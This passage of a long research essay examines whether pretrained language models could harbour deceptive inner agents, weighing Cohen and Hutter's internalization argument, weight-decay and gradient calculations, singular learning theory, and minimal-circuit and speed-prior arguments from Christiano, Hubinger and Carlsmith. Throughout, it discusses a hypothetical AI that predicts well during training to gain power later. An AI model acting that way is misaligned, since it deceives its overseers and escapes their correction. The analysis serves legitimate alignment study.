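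This is a good answer to the 2008 argument, because a part that wants only an accurate next token gains nothing from Model M. It's a weaker answer to deceptive alignment. An instrumental predictor already has a goal in the world, so it has a use for Model M, but Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how much extra information the connection takes. It might not take much for a network that has read many descriptions of how language models work. The agent has no evidence from experience to favor Model M, because nothing it observes during pretraining depends on its own outputs. Both models will always fit its data equally well, so it could only arrive at Model M by reading and inference.

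Cohen and Hutter also object that the agent would need a view of what it is. It couldn't deduce from physics whether it is a subroutine, the whole network, or a series of networks linked by parameter updates, and planning programs work well without any such view. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that the agent needn't think of itself as one thing that survives each update, since it could care about what its successors do. *Scheming AIs* goes further and suggests that a model could decide that "whoever it is," and whatever the date, it will probably do better by performing well now and gaining power later. This takes very little knowledge of its situation, but the model must want something that power would help it get.

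### Whether hard prediction needs search

The poster's main opponent in the comments on the 2023 post made the strongest case for such a goal, arguing that hard prediction requires something like planning inside the network. To predict the next line of a program, a model must infer what the programmer is trying to do and find a sensible way to continue, all in a single pass. Mathematical proofs are similar, because a mathematician may think for an hour between lines, and only the lines appear in the text. Another commenter gave the example of a list that pairs scrambled codes with the text that produced them. Predicting the text from the code means solving a search problem, even though no person in the text is planning anything.

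*Conditioning Predictive Models* largely accepts this. A model predicting tomorrow's posts on a forum can't simulate the entire world, so it has to select which parts are worth modeling. The paper concludes that any practical, competent predictor probably uses some internal optimization, and so counts as a mesa-optimizer in some sense.

The opponent's main example, finding the best move in chess, was less decisive. The opponent also mentioned that AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search procedure, still plays at a rating above 2400 with the search turned off, better than 99% of human players. The rating doesn't show whether the network is searching internally or has learned to recognize good moves without searching.

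If the predictor does search, the loss may not determine what the search is for. The opponent argued this by analogy to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. People rarely think about this and instead care about things like honor and kindness, which began as useful rules of thumb. A predictor's search might likewise end up with goals that have little to do with predicting tokens. The poster replied that any goal the search had must, in practice, lower the loss on a single token in a single pass, and that such a goal would be unlikely to become a desire for long-range effects on the world.

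The evolutionary analogy is weak here. Evolution selected people based on the effects of their actions in the world. Those who cared about their reputation acted on that concern, which presumably helped them have children. Pretraining never scores a base model on the effects of its outputs in the world, so it gives no comparable support to caring about those effects.

### The actress and the planner

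Yudkowsky has often compared a language model to an actress. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one version, in which an actress learns to predict every individual drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn not to make her drunk, because being drunk would make her confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. A language model should therefore be able to predict angry or kind people without being angry or kind.

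This argument seems right about prediction loss. Whatever does the predicting need not resemble the people it predicts. But the actress also has goals of her own, which she has in the analogy only because she is human. She acquired them outside the theater, in a life where pursuing them had consequences. A base model is trained only to predict, which corresponds to her performing on stage, so the analogy doesn't explain where the model's private goals would come from.

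*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, compares the actress argument with a result about arithmetic. Researchers trained small networks on sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and found that the networks place the numbers on a circle and use trigonometry to add them. Simplicia asks why the actress argument doesn't also imply, falsely, that the networks couldn't have learned to predict the answers by actually doing the arithmetic. Doomimir answers that being drunk would interfere with prediction, whereas with arithmetic there is nothing to keep separate. Simplicia later objects that the analogy assumes an agent that uses a model to minimize the loss, whereas a language model is the model itself, not "an agent that has a model."

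Doomimir replies that this is true only for now. He expects powerful systems to work by general-purpose search that can be pointed at different targets, which requires something like a "goal slot." The opponent under the 2023 post argued nearly the opposite, that the search would have no clean goal slot and would therefore keep its own goals whichever character it played.

Prediction seems to favor Doomimir's picture, at least for the part of the network that models people. One chess player is trying to win, while a parent playing a small child may be trying to lose. A planner that could pursue only one goal would predict one of them badly. A planner that takes its goal from the text does better, as the poster suggested in describing shared machinery that receives different goals for different characters. The whole network could still have another goal, as a human actor does, but its ability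 to plan for many characters is not evidence that it does.

Cohen and Hutter make a related point against what they call the rational subroutine argument, which they attribute to a 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky. The argument is that anything able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this ability will be used to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter describe a planning routine as a function that takes a goal, a set of available actions, and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The routine can work out which keystrokes to use, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails.

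The plan would be dangerous if the routine's available actions were defined as writing values into the computer's own memory, because writing out the plan would then carry it out. Imitating people gives a predictor no reason to define the actions this way, since those people don't act by changing its memory. Cohen and Hutter add that human planning is "a bit lazy," so simulating it doesn't require planning that would seize every available resource.

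Their answer works well against the claim that planning ability alone is dangerous. It is weaker if the planner isn't a function with separate inputs, because a goal might then be spread through the same machinery that models the world and chooses tokens. It also doesn't cover software that carries out whatever the model writes. If a simulated character plans to send emails and the software sends them, the plan has real effects, but it is still the character's plan and its goal comes from the text.

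### Where the goal would come from

In a separate forum exchange, one participant put the chance that "GPT-29" would be a powerful agent with desires to influence the real world at about 5%, saying they would be surprised but that people know too little about these systems to rule it out. The other participant thought the argument moved too quickly from a system with unintended goals to one that wants to survive and affect the world. Their example was a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. When the coin was moved, the agent still went right. It had learned the wrong goal, but one that was still inside the game. They thought a predictor's mistaken goals would likewise be about which tokens to output.

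The first participant replied that, by this reasoning, the game agent's goals could only be about which buttons to press. GPT can clearly represent things in the real world, or it couldn't predict text about them so well. It therefore has the knowledge needed for a real-world goal. But the game agent's button presses moved a character around a level, and its training reward depended on where the character went. A base model's outputs change nothing that its training measures, so there is much less reason for its goals to extend past the output.

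A commenter on the 2023 post tried to describe how such a goal might form anyway. They imagined a network that runs two simulated characters at once, one on each side, with a switch that chooses between their outputs. One character happens to be a paperclip maximizer pretending to be a language model. Its side of the network has learned some patterns in text that the other side hasn't, so training keeps using it and gradually makes it permanent. The commenter called this "complicated and vague speculation" and offered it only to show that the possibility hadn't been excluded. The poster replied that training would keep the useful patterns and remove the character. Whether it would depends on how training treats parts of a network that do nothing.

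The reply therefore depends mainly on the goal. Knowledge about training and planning can both improve predictions, so it is reasonable to expect a capable enough predictor to have some of each. A lasting goal of the network's own doesn't improve predictions, and the ability to hide it only avoids a penalty. The most plausible source of such a goal is the machinery for predicting people, who do have long-term goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that gradient descent might repurpose this machinery relatively easily to make the model itself deceptive. According to the paper, this is especially likely once reinforcement learning begins and the model is no longer trained only to predict.

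## Whether training removes parts that do nothing

An instrumental predictor adds nothing to the loss as long as it predicts as well as a plain predictor. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would still gradually remove it, even if it had somehow formed with all the beliefs its plan requires. They call this process internalization and base their argument on how little the agent has to do while it waits.

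### A job for a rock

The network can predict well only if some part of it works out how a human would continue the text. Cohen and Hutter call this part the subimitator. The agent can give the subimitator inputs that lead it to run the right computation, or pass the subimitator's answer to the network's output, and one of these may happen by default. So during training, the agent only has to approve what the subimitator produces.

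Cohen and Hutter argue that a constant "yes" could replace the agent without changing a single prediction. They compare the agent to the queen in the television series *The Crown*, who never makes a decision. Her mother tells her that it is very hard to have such power and never act on it, but Cohen and Hutter think a rock could do the job at least as well. They expect any commonly used inductive bias to favor the constant "yes" over the agent. Even without a preference for simplicity, they add, the agent's parameters would be more useful if they identified exceptions or plausible alternatives to the subimitator's answer.

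The word "internalization" comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who meant something slightly different by it. In their version, training adjusts the agent's objective until the agent actually shares the training objective, whereas in Cohen and Hutter's version no agent remains. Hubinger and colleagues contrasted internalization with "crystallization," in which the agent cooperates so fully that its own objective hardly affects its outputs, so training has little effect on that objective. They expected the objective to stay locked in from then on, "excepting random drift" and any penalties on computation or description length. Cohen and Hutter reply that their argument applies even after crystallization. Their argument relies heavily on those same exceptions, so the two papers are closer than they look.

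The agent and the subimitator might also share parameters. The argument still applies to any parameters that only the agent uses, so the hardest case is an agent that lies wholly inside the subimitator. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that names the subject of an image or the artist of an audio file. If the training data stop including audio, the network gradually loses the ability to name artists, because training keeps adjusting the shared parameters for images alone. They expect the agent's decision-making to degrade in the same way once a constant "yes" can replace it.

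The comparison isn't exact, because the agent still has to say "yes" on every token, whereas nothing depends on the audio skill once the audio stops. But training no longer exercises the agent's ability to say "no" at the right moment, or the goal behind it. If an update damages this ability and the agent says "no" on an ordinary sentence, the loss rises and gradient descent corrects the mistake. The correction only has to bring back the "yes", and it has no tendency to restore the goal or the conditions for acting on it.

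Cohen and Hutter say this is "not a knockdown argument." It depends on the network's architecture, and they put much more trust in arguments that don't, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like. They also think it very unlikely that an agent could protect its own parameters from training, while Hubinger and colleagues consider it possible.

Their argument treats three pressures as one. The first is competition for capacity, in which gradient descent reuses an agent's parameters because another use would lower the loss. The second is drift, in which unrelated training updates damage the agent. The third is weight decay, which shrinks the agent's parameters whether or not anything else could use them. These pressures act on different parts of a network, and only competition for capacity comes from the loss that the agent causes or prevents.

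### Where the loss gradient reaches

Consider one neuron in a network. It multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$, outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a second weight $b$ scales that output before it reaches the rest of the network. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's contribution, then the gradients on one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g\,\max(0, ax), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \begin{cases} g\,b\,x & \text{if } ax > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } ax < 0.\end{cases}$$

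If $ax$ is negative on every training text, both gradients are always zero. The same is true of any idle parameter, meaning one that can change slightly without changing any output on the training data. Its gradient is the effect of the parameter on the outputs multiplied by the effect of the outputs on the loss, and the first factor is zero.

Gradient descent changes parameters in small steps that lower the loss. No small step in truly idle parameters lowers it, so competition for capacity can't change them, even if the network could make much better use of them.

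A neuron that is active but disconnected is easier to reuse. If its outgoing weight $b$ is zero, the neuron doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weight $a$ has no gradient. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the general form: if a layer puts zero weight on one of its inputs, the weights that produce that input can take any values without affecting the loss. But $b$ still has a gradient. If the neuron's activity tracks the network's errors, $b$ moves away from zero, the neuron starts to influence predictions, and $a$ begins to receive gradients too. Training can therefore start using parts that are already computing something, but not parts that stay silent on all the training data.

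The approving agent falls somewhere between these cases. Its "yes" may pass through a switch whose output levels off near 1, reaching 0.9997 for an input of 8 and 0.999994 for an input of 12. Small changes to the parameters that feed such a switch barely alter the prediction, so the gradients for those parameters are close to zero but not exactly zero. These gradients shrink as the "yes" becomes firmer, so training would repurpose the parameters more slowly than Cohen and Hutter's description suggests.

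### Drift

A part of the network can change what it does even if its own parameters stay fixed, because training changes what its inputs from earlier layers represent. Weights that once recognized the end of training might later respond to French poetry, or to nothing. Where the agent shares parameters with parts that help with prediction, updates made to improve prediction also change the agent directly. Gradient descent also estimates each update from a small batch of text, and the resulting noise can keep parameters moving among settings with equal loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) discusses mathematical work on this kind of movement in networks whose loss is already near zero.

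How strongly the noise affects nearly idle parameters depends on the optimizer. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write the update for AdamW, the usual choice for large language models, in a form equivalent to

$$w_t = (1-\eta\gamma)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. $m_t$ and $s_t$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, gradients consistently around 0.001 and gradients consistently around 0.000001 produce steps of about the same size, so a nearly idle weight can move as fast as an important one.

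Suppose such a weight gets gradients that are pure noise, independent from batch to batch. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, it eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta/2\gamma}$, or about 0.039. Decay reduces a starting value of 0.05 to about 0.0025 after 100,000 steps, which is about a fifteenth of that standard deviation. A truly idle weight gets no such noise. Levine notes that modern language models often use smooth versions of the on-off rule in the neuron above. These rarely output exactly zero, so an unused part of a language model is more likely to be nearly idle than truly idle.

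An agent could still survive this if it is spread over many weights, because independent noise partly cancels in a sum. If 10,000 such weights all contribute in the same direction, what remains of their starting values adds up to 25, while the noise adds up to only about 4. The noise in a real network isn't independent across weights, so the calculation is only a guide to the sizes involved.

### Weight decay

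For a truly idle weight, the second term in the AdamW rule vanishes and only the shrinkage remains. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give 0.1 as the typical decay setting for language models. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps the fraction left is

$$(1 - 0.0003 \times 0.1)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

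The weight halves about every 23,000 steps. When a signal passes through two idle layers in a row, the weights in both shrink, and the signal falls to about 0.25% of its original strength.

Active weights shrink by the same factor at each step, but their gradients build them up again. Wang and Aitchison show that this makes every weight a running average of its recent updates, over a period of roughly $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps, or 33,000 in this example. The period also determines how far back training data influence the final model, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025). Parts that stopped helping with predictions several periods ago will mostly be gone, whatever they used to do.

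Five percent is probably too low for a real training run, because engineers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Bergsma and colleagues show that the surviving fraction then depends on the average rate. In the standard schedule they describe, the rate warms up briefly and then falls smoothly to a tenth of its peak. Ignoring the warmup, the average rate is 55% of the peak, so an untouched weight in the example keeps about 19% of its size. Under the schedule they prefer, in which the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the weight keeps about 22%.

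Timing matters more. On the straight-line schedule, a weight that becomes idle with a tenth of the training steps left loses only about 1.5% of its size. An instrumental predictor needs fairly advanced knowledge before its plan makes sense, so it seems more likely to form late in training than early, when weight decay would have time to remove it.

Longer training doesn't necessarily remove more of these parts either. Wang and Aitchison found that the best averaging period, measured as a share of the dataset, stays roughly constant as datasets grow. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, a half and all of a web text dataset, and the best weight decay setting fell as the amount of text increased. An engineer who keeps that share constant trains for more steps on a larger dataset but shrinks the weights less at each step, so the fraction of an unused weight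 left at the end hardly changes.

Shrinking a part's weights may not reduce its effect on the output. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If all the weights feeding such a layer shrink to 5% of their size, the layer scales the result back up and the output is the same. Wang and Aitchison prove a theorem for networks where this is true throughout, so the overall size of the weights doesn't affect the output. An idle part with its own normalization layer could therefore shrink without losing any of its function. If it shares the layer with active parts, they keep their size while it shrinks, so its share of the total falls and normalization doesn't restore it. Experiments with deliberately unused parts can show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

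### The Bayesian version

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general account of why learning might avoid unnecessary machinery. It applies to a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all the possible settings of a network's parameters. A region of parameter space can gain weight by containing settings that predict better or by containing more settings that predict well. For a large number $n$ of samples, minus the logarithm of a region's total weight is approximately

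$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly good settings become scarce as the required fit becomes tighter. A lower $F$ means more weight.

In an ordinary statistical model every parameter adds one half to $\lambda$. Neural networks have a smaller $\lambda$ than their parameter count would give. Suppose two weights in series, $a$ and $b$, multiply each other and the best prediction requires their product to be zero. Near the optimum the excess loss behaves like $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Levine uses this function as an example and finds that $\lambda$ is one half, where counting parameters would give one.

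Suppose an agent requires parameters that add 1,000 to the coefficient, as much as 2,000 parameters would in an ordinary model. After a trillion tokens, the penalty on its region is larger by 1,000 × ln(10¹²), or about 27,600 nats. That is about 0.000000028 nats per token. The earlier agent that deviated slightly on one token in 100,000 increased the loss per token by about fourteen times that amount.

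Yet for a Bayesian learner, this tiny penalty is decisive if nothing offsets it. If two regions have equal loss, the odds against the agent's region are $10^{12{,}000}$ to one, and the preference for the smaller coefficient grows with the amount of data, as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) explains. But a very small improvement in prediction could offset the penalty. If the agent's machinery improved predictions by a millionth of a nat per token, its region would overtake the simpler one after about 24 billion tokens. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such switches, in which most of the posterior probability jumps from one region to another at a critical amount of data.

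The formula also puts no penalty on idle parameters. Their values don't affect the loss, so they add nothing to $\lambda$, and the data don't change the probabilities the prior gave those values. A Bayesian learner penalizes an agent for the parameters that must hold particular values to keep its predictions accurate. Random values presumably form a working agent very rarely, but if an agent consisted only of free parameters, more data wouldn't change its probability.

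Gradient descent need not behave this way. It takes small steps along a single path from a random starting point, so it can't jump to a distant region just because that region contains more good solutions. If the agent's region and the simpler one have equal loss, the gradient doesn't point from one to the other, and if a ridge of higher loss separates them, the network may stay where it is. The theory also assumes independent samples, but the tokens of a text depend on one another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but says its relation to gradient descent is conjectural for systems such as transformers, the networks behind language models. Levine also treats this relation as a central open question, though he notes work that derives gradient descent as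 an approximation to a Bayesian rule.

### Room to spare

Parts of a network compete for capacity only when it is scarce, and large networks often have plenty. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that large networks can reach zero error on their training data even when the labels are random noise. A two-layer network needs only $2n + d$ parameters to fit any labels on $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each. A network that can memorize noise on top of whatever else it does doesn't urgently need the parameters an agent uses.

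Language models differ because they usually have far more training tokens than parameters. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that reaching a given loss takes the least compute at around 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, was trained on 286 per parameter. Such a model can't memorize all its text, so nearly any parameter has other possible uses.

Those uses may lower the loss very little, however. Suppose doubling a network's size would lower its loss by 0.02 nats, and an agent occupies a millionth of its parameters, or 70,000 in a model with 70 billion. Putting those parameters to average use would lower the loss by about 0.00000003 nats per token. This is close to the Bayesian penalty above, but gradient descent only reaches the gain if a series of small improvements leads to it.

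An agent might also have few parameters of its own. Predicting people who plan seems to require some machinery for planning. If the agent uses the same machinery, training keeps that machinery because it improves prediction, despite weight decay and competition for capacity. The agent's own parameters might encode only a goal and a rule for when to act on it, and even the goal could reuse the network's representation of something people commonly want.

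Cohen and Hutter answer this with their audio example, which works for the agent's rule for acting because that rule has no use on the training data. The example works less well for planning and knowledge of human goals, which don't degrade because predicting text keeps using them. Since the agent shares these parts with the predictor, the internalization argument applies to less of the agent. It still applies to the connection between a goal and the network's own outputs, and without that connection the network has only an ability to predict people who have goals.

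### An agent there from the start

Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher, suggested in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that training wouldn't need to build an agent if random networks already contain agents. He started from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Some versions of it hold that a large random network already contains small subnetworks suited to the task, and that training mainly finds and strengthens one of these "tickets."

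Demski imagines someone designing a second training procedure that teaches a network the same behavior on the original training data but harmful behavior on certain other inputs. Attackers can do something like this by planting examples in a model's training data. If the second procedure succeeds by finding a ticket, that ticket must already have been in the random network. The original procedure could find it too, and nothing in the original data would rule it out, since it performs well on all of that data. Demski first devised the argument to discredit this version of the hypothesis because the conclusion seemed silly to him, but by the time he wrote the post, he was no longer sure it was silly.

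The argument shows at most that a harmful ticket exists. It does not show how often ordinary training would select it. Only the second procedure has examples that single out the harmful behavior. Other tickets would also fit the original data but do something harmless or useless on the remaining inputs, and these may vastly outnumber the harmful ones.

A commenter also doubted that a weak version of the agent would last. The commenter argued that deceiving the training process only helps a model that is already fairly good at it, just as lying doesn't help terrible liars. Small updates could reduce a faint tendency to deceive while also lowering the loss. Demski agreed that this depends on the training method. He was disputing the assumption, common to several safety proposals, that a network is free of deception when training begins.

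Weight decay applies more directly to his suggestion than to any other version of the inner agent, because Bergsma and colleagues derived their formula to measure how much of a network's random starting weights remains. In the examples above, the weights of a ticket that stayed idle throughout training would shrink to between 5% and 22% of their original size. To keep its weights at full strength, the ticket would have to contribute to predictions during training, and training would then adjust it to improve those predictions.

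## Whether the smallest or fastest predictor can contain an agent

Gradient descent may leave an agent in a network because no series of small improvements removes it. A search that examined every possible predictor would not have that limitation. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest predictor that was accurate enough could still contain an agent if it were chosen by such a search.

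He asked this about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each compute a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, joined by wires that never form a loop. Its size is the number of gates. Each gate runs once per input, so the size also measures how much computation the circuit does. A program's length doesn't limit its computation in this way, since a short program can run for an enormously long time. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) relies on this difference when it proposes a Bayesian prior based on circuit size instead of program length.

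Christiano was fairly convinced that agents are a problem for Solomonoff's predictor, which favors short programs however long they run. He blamed "too much compute" and suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve an agent.

### Skipping to "yes"

An instrumental predictor has to work out the answer to "Should I predict well?" Christiano's intuition was that a circuit could answer "yes" without that reasoning. That circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to predict badly. Cohen and Hutter's constant "yes" applies the same idea to training.

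If the agent has cleanly separate parts, the claim is easy to prove. Let $D(x)$ be 1 when the agent decides to cooperate on input $x$, let $P(x)$ be its best prediction, and let $B(x)$ be what it outputs otherwise. The whole circuit is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} P(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 1\\ B(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 0.\end{cases}$$

An instrumental predictor has $D(x) = 1$ on every training input. $P$ alone therefore gives the same outputs as $C$ on those inputs, without the gates for $D$, $B$ and the switch between $P$ and $B$. So $C$ can't be the smallest circuit that gives those outputs.

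Christiano also explained the intuition by saying that if the agent solves the problem, it already contains a smaller circuit that does the computation needed to solve it. Taking the smallest circuit overall covers every possible way of extracting that computation, including ways no engineer would think of.

### Why no proof followed

Real circuits needn't divide into $D$, $P$ and $B$. Suppose the decision takes 1,000 gates, and 990 of them also help with prediction because they model what people want. Replacing the decision with "yes" then saves only ten gates, but that is enough to show that the circuit wasn't the smallest. The proof fails if every gate involved in the decision also computes something the predictions need.

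Christiano considered an extreme case in which the agent is cryptographically obfuscated, and no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into a smaller one that still works. He thought this ruled out most of the obvious ways to construct a proof. A commenter correctly objected that the procedure needn't be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. But it is harder to prove that the circuit exists without a practical way to build it. Obfuscation normally adds gates, so an obfuscated circuit probably isn't the smallest. But the smallest circuit might be just as hard to read, because it would reuse the same gates for many purposes.

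Christiano considered definitions the most serious difficulty. One commenter proposed that a circuit contains a daemon if it displays more optimization than the problem requires, then found a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict an agent whose choices include random mistakes, and some prediction errors are allowed. The smallest circuit won't use gates to memorize the mistakes, so its outputs serve the agent's goals better than the agent's own choices do. Under the proposed definition, the circuit would contain a daemon merely because it left out noise.

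Another commenter imagined a small program that plans a salesman's route by trying every possibility. If several routes are acceptable, the order in which the program tries them can favor a particular city without making the program larger. Prediction loss allows less of this bias, since only one distribution minimizes it. But Christiano asked about the smallest circuit that predicts at "some level of accuracy," and many different outputs can reach a fixed level. A deviation that required no extra gates could therefore remain in the smallest circuit.

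### Agents that come with the task

Some prediction tasks require an agent. One commenter proposed a series of games in which a circuit has to predict the opponent's moves. The opponent is an agent, so the circuit contains an adversarial agent too. This may seem unfair because the task required one, so the commenter added that the opponent knows later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent plays as a different agent would, one that looks for a strategy whose best response has the strongest counter-response. The smallest circuit that predicts those moves contains this agent as well. Anyone who relies on the circuit wins the training games but loses the later ones.

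The agent in this example is a simulated character. The plan to mislead came from the opponent who produced the data, and the search for a small circuit only copied it.

A different example has no agent in the data. Suppose a circuit has to do as well as humans at leaving descendants in some range of environments. Working out every action from that one goal would take a lot of computation, so a smaller circuit might directly want useful things such as tasty food and friends. It would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. A commenter in the thread accepted this and distinguished upstream daemons, which want something that tends to produce good performance, from downstream daemons, which perform well in order to get something else. The commenter said that the argument about skipping to "yes" plausibly applies only to downstream daemons, which include the instrumental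 predictor, and thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much easier to deal with.

Like the earlier analogy to evolution, this example is about acting in the world. The comparable shortcuts for a predictor would be shortcuts to good predictions.

### A circuit that learns

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, tried to settle the question with a task that is easiest to solve by learning. He starts with a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data." He assumes that the smallest circuit that does well enough on the set searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. He also assumes that for at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive. This might happen if the search favors simple programs and the simplest one that performs well is an optimizer with a goal of its own.

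Hubinger then combines the $N$ tasks into one. The combined task picks one of the originals at random and never moves to another. If a circuit $C$ earns an expected reward of $R_i(C)$ on task $i$, requiring an expected reward of at least $r$ on the combined task means requiring

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(C) \ge r.$$

That is the same requirement as before, so the same circuit is the smallest that meets it. This circuit still runs a deceptive policy on one kind of input. So if both assumptions hold, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

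The construction works because pressure to save gates shapes the search for a policy, but the policy that the search returns only has to perform well and needn't be the fastest. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee." He adds that the circuit is in a sense trying to do the right thing, since it looks for a good policy and runs it.

One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search at all. If saving gates removes deception, it should also remove the search and store only its result. Hubinger answered that stored results take more room with each added task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored policy took 10,000 gates and a learning procedure took 10 million, the learning procedure would be smaller for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter agreed that a giant table would be larger given enough tasks, but still expected the best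 circuit to be a collection of good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

The thread under Christiano's question gives a rough way to compare the size of a search with the size of a memorized table. A circuit can reproduce $t$ steps of a program with on the order of $t^2$ gates, so a search that takes 64,000 steps on a 40-bit input would need around 4 billion gates. A table of answers for every 40-bit input would have about a trillion rows. The search loses this size advantage once its running time grows about as fast as the table does.

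Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof doesn't use any property of deception, or the assumption that the circuit searches. It would also work for circuits that output "banana" on one of the tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said he included the account of searching to make the assumptions plausible. The result therefore depends on the unproven assumption that a search inside the smallest circuit would find a deceptive policy.

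Text does include tasks like Hubinger's. A document may give several examples of an unfamiliar pattern and then continue it, and a predictor that learns the pattern while reading will have lower loss. But whatever procedure it learns has to run inside the same circuit and only has to predict the rest of that document. To be deceptive, the learned procedure would also need a goal beyond the document and some idea of how predicting well would serve that goal. For most patterns in text, a direct rule seems much easier to find than such a procedure.

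A later commenter on Christiano's question called Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing," then asked whether the search for small circuits can itself produce deception or is always "an innocent bystander." In the examples above, the agent comes from the data, the task or a second search inside the circuit. If that is always true, penalizing computation might still keep agents out, as long as the penalty also applied to any search the circuit runs.

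### How long it takes to decide

*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists three things a speed bias can penalize: a network's total size, the average number of computations it performs on a task, and its depth, the length of its longest chain of gates. These can conflict, since a giant table may be quick to consult but still need an enormous number of gates. An instrumental predictor's extra decision appears to count against it on all three.

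Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers deceptive models to be at a disadvantage only in speed. A model that wants gold coins has to take "at least a couple of extra steps" to conclude that it should do well in training for now. It needn't store that conclusion in its parameters, since it can reach it again each time it runs. Hubinger sees some hope in this but expects a strong speed bias to produce poor models. He cites a result from networks trained to translate: of those that fit the training data almost perfectly, the smallest did worst on new data. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* relays a reply from Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data. The translation result therefore doesn't apply directly to language models.

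To Carlsmith, deciding to do well in training seems easy, but repeatedly checking whether it is time to stop seems harder, especially if people are setting traps. He compares the check to planning a crime in a police state where the police keep trying to trick you into committing one. Ordinary text contains few such traps, but a predictor would still have to distinguish training text from text that arrives after training.

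He also roughly estimates how much deciding to do well would add to the loss. In a network with 1,000 layers and at most about 10,000 sequential steps per input, the decision might take ten steps, during which the network makes no progress on its task. It would then use about 0.1% of the computation. If doubling a network lowers its loss by 0.02 nats, as in the earlier example about spare capacity, losing 0.1% of it adds about 0.00003 nats per token. That is about seventy times the average loss added by a 0.04-nat deviation on one token in 100,000.

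But a predictor can work on the prediction while the agent decides, because the agent will want the best prediction in nearly every case. Ten steps are about one layer's work in Carlsmith's network. If the decision used 1% of that layer while the rest kept predicting, it would take 0.001% of the computation, and the added loss would fall to about 0.0000003 nats.

The agent might also decide once and reuse the decision. Carlsmith mentions this possibility for models with some form of memory, and a standard language model has one within each document, because later tokens can use results computed at earlier ones. Over 2,000 tokens, a single decision would take a two-thousandth as much computation per token as deciding at every token. The check for whether training has ended is harder to reuse, since any new token might be evidence that it has. An agent could instead store the decision to do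 well in its parameters, but Carlsmith points out that training might then keep the decision and remove the goal behind it.

Whether even the full 0.1% matters depends on what it competes with. Carlsmith compares it with the parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal, which he puts at no more than a millionth of the total. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal. The speed prior in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) implies a very different exchange rate, because it penalizes a program as much for thinking twice as long as for being one bit longer. Running 0.1% longer then costs

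$$\log_2 1.001 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits},$$

so an agent with a description just one bit shorter would come out well ahead. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent deception. The tuning has to set this exchange rate, and neither Carlsmith's comparison nor the speed prior derives one from gradient descent.

Carlsmith thinks both effects could easily disappear in the noise of training. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) goes further for DeepSeek-r1-Zero, a model that reinforcement learning taught to reason at length before answering. It guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for such a model. It gives a 75% chance that, if a short passage of scheming were inserted at the start of the model's reasoning, training would fail to remove it, even with a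 mild penalty on length. The post doesn't test this prediction. It also reports that the model's reasoning shows no scheming in its regular training environments, and attributes this mainly to causes other than speed, including the influence of human text.

### From circuits to trained networks

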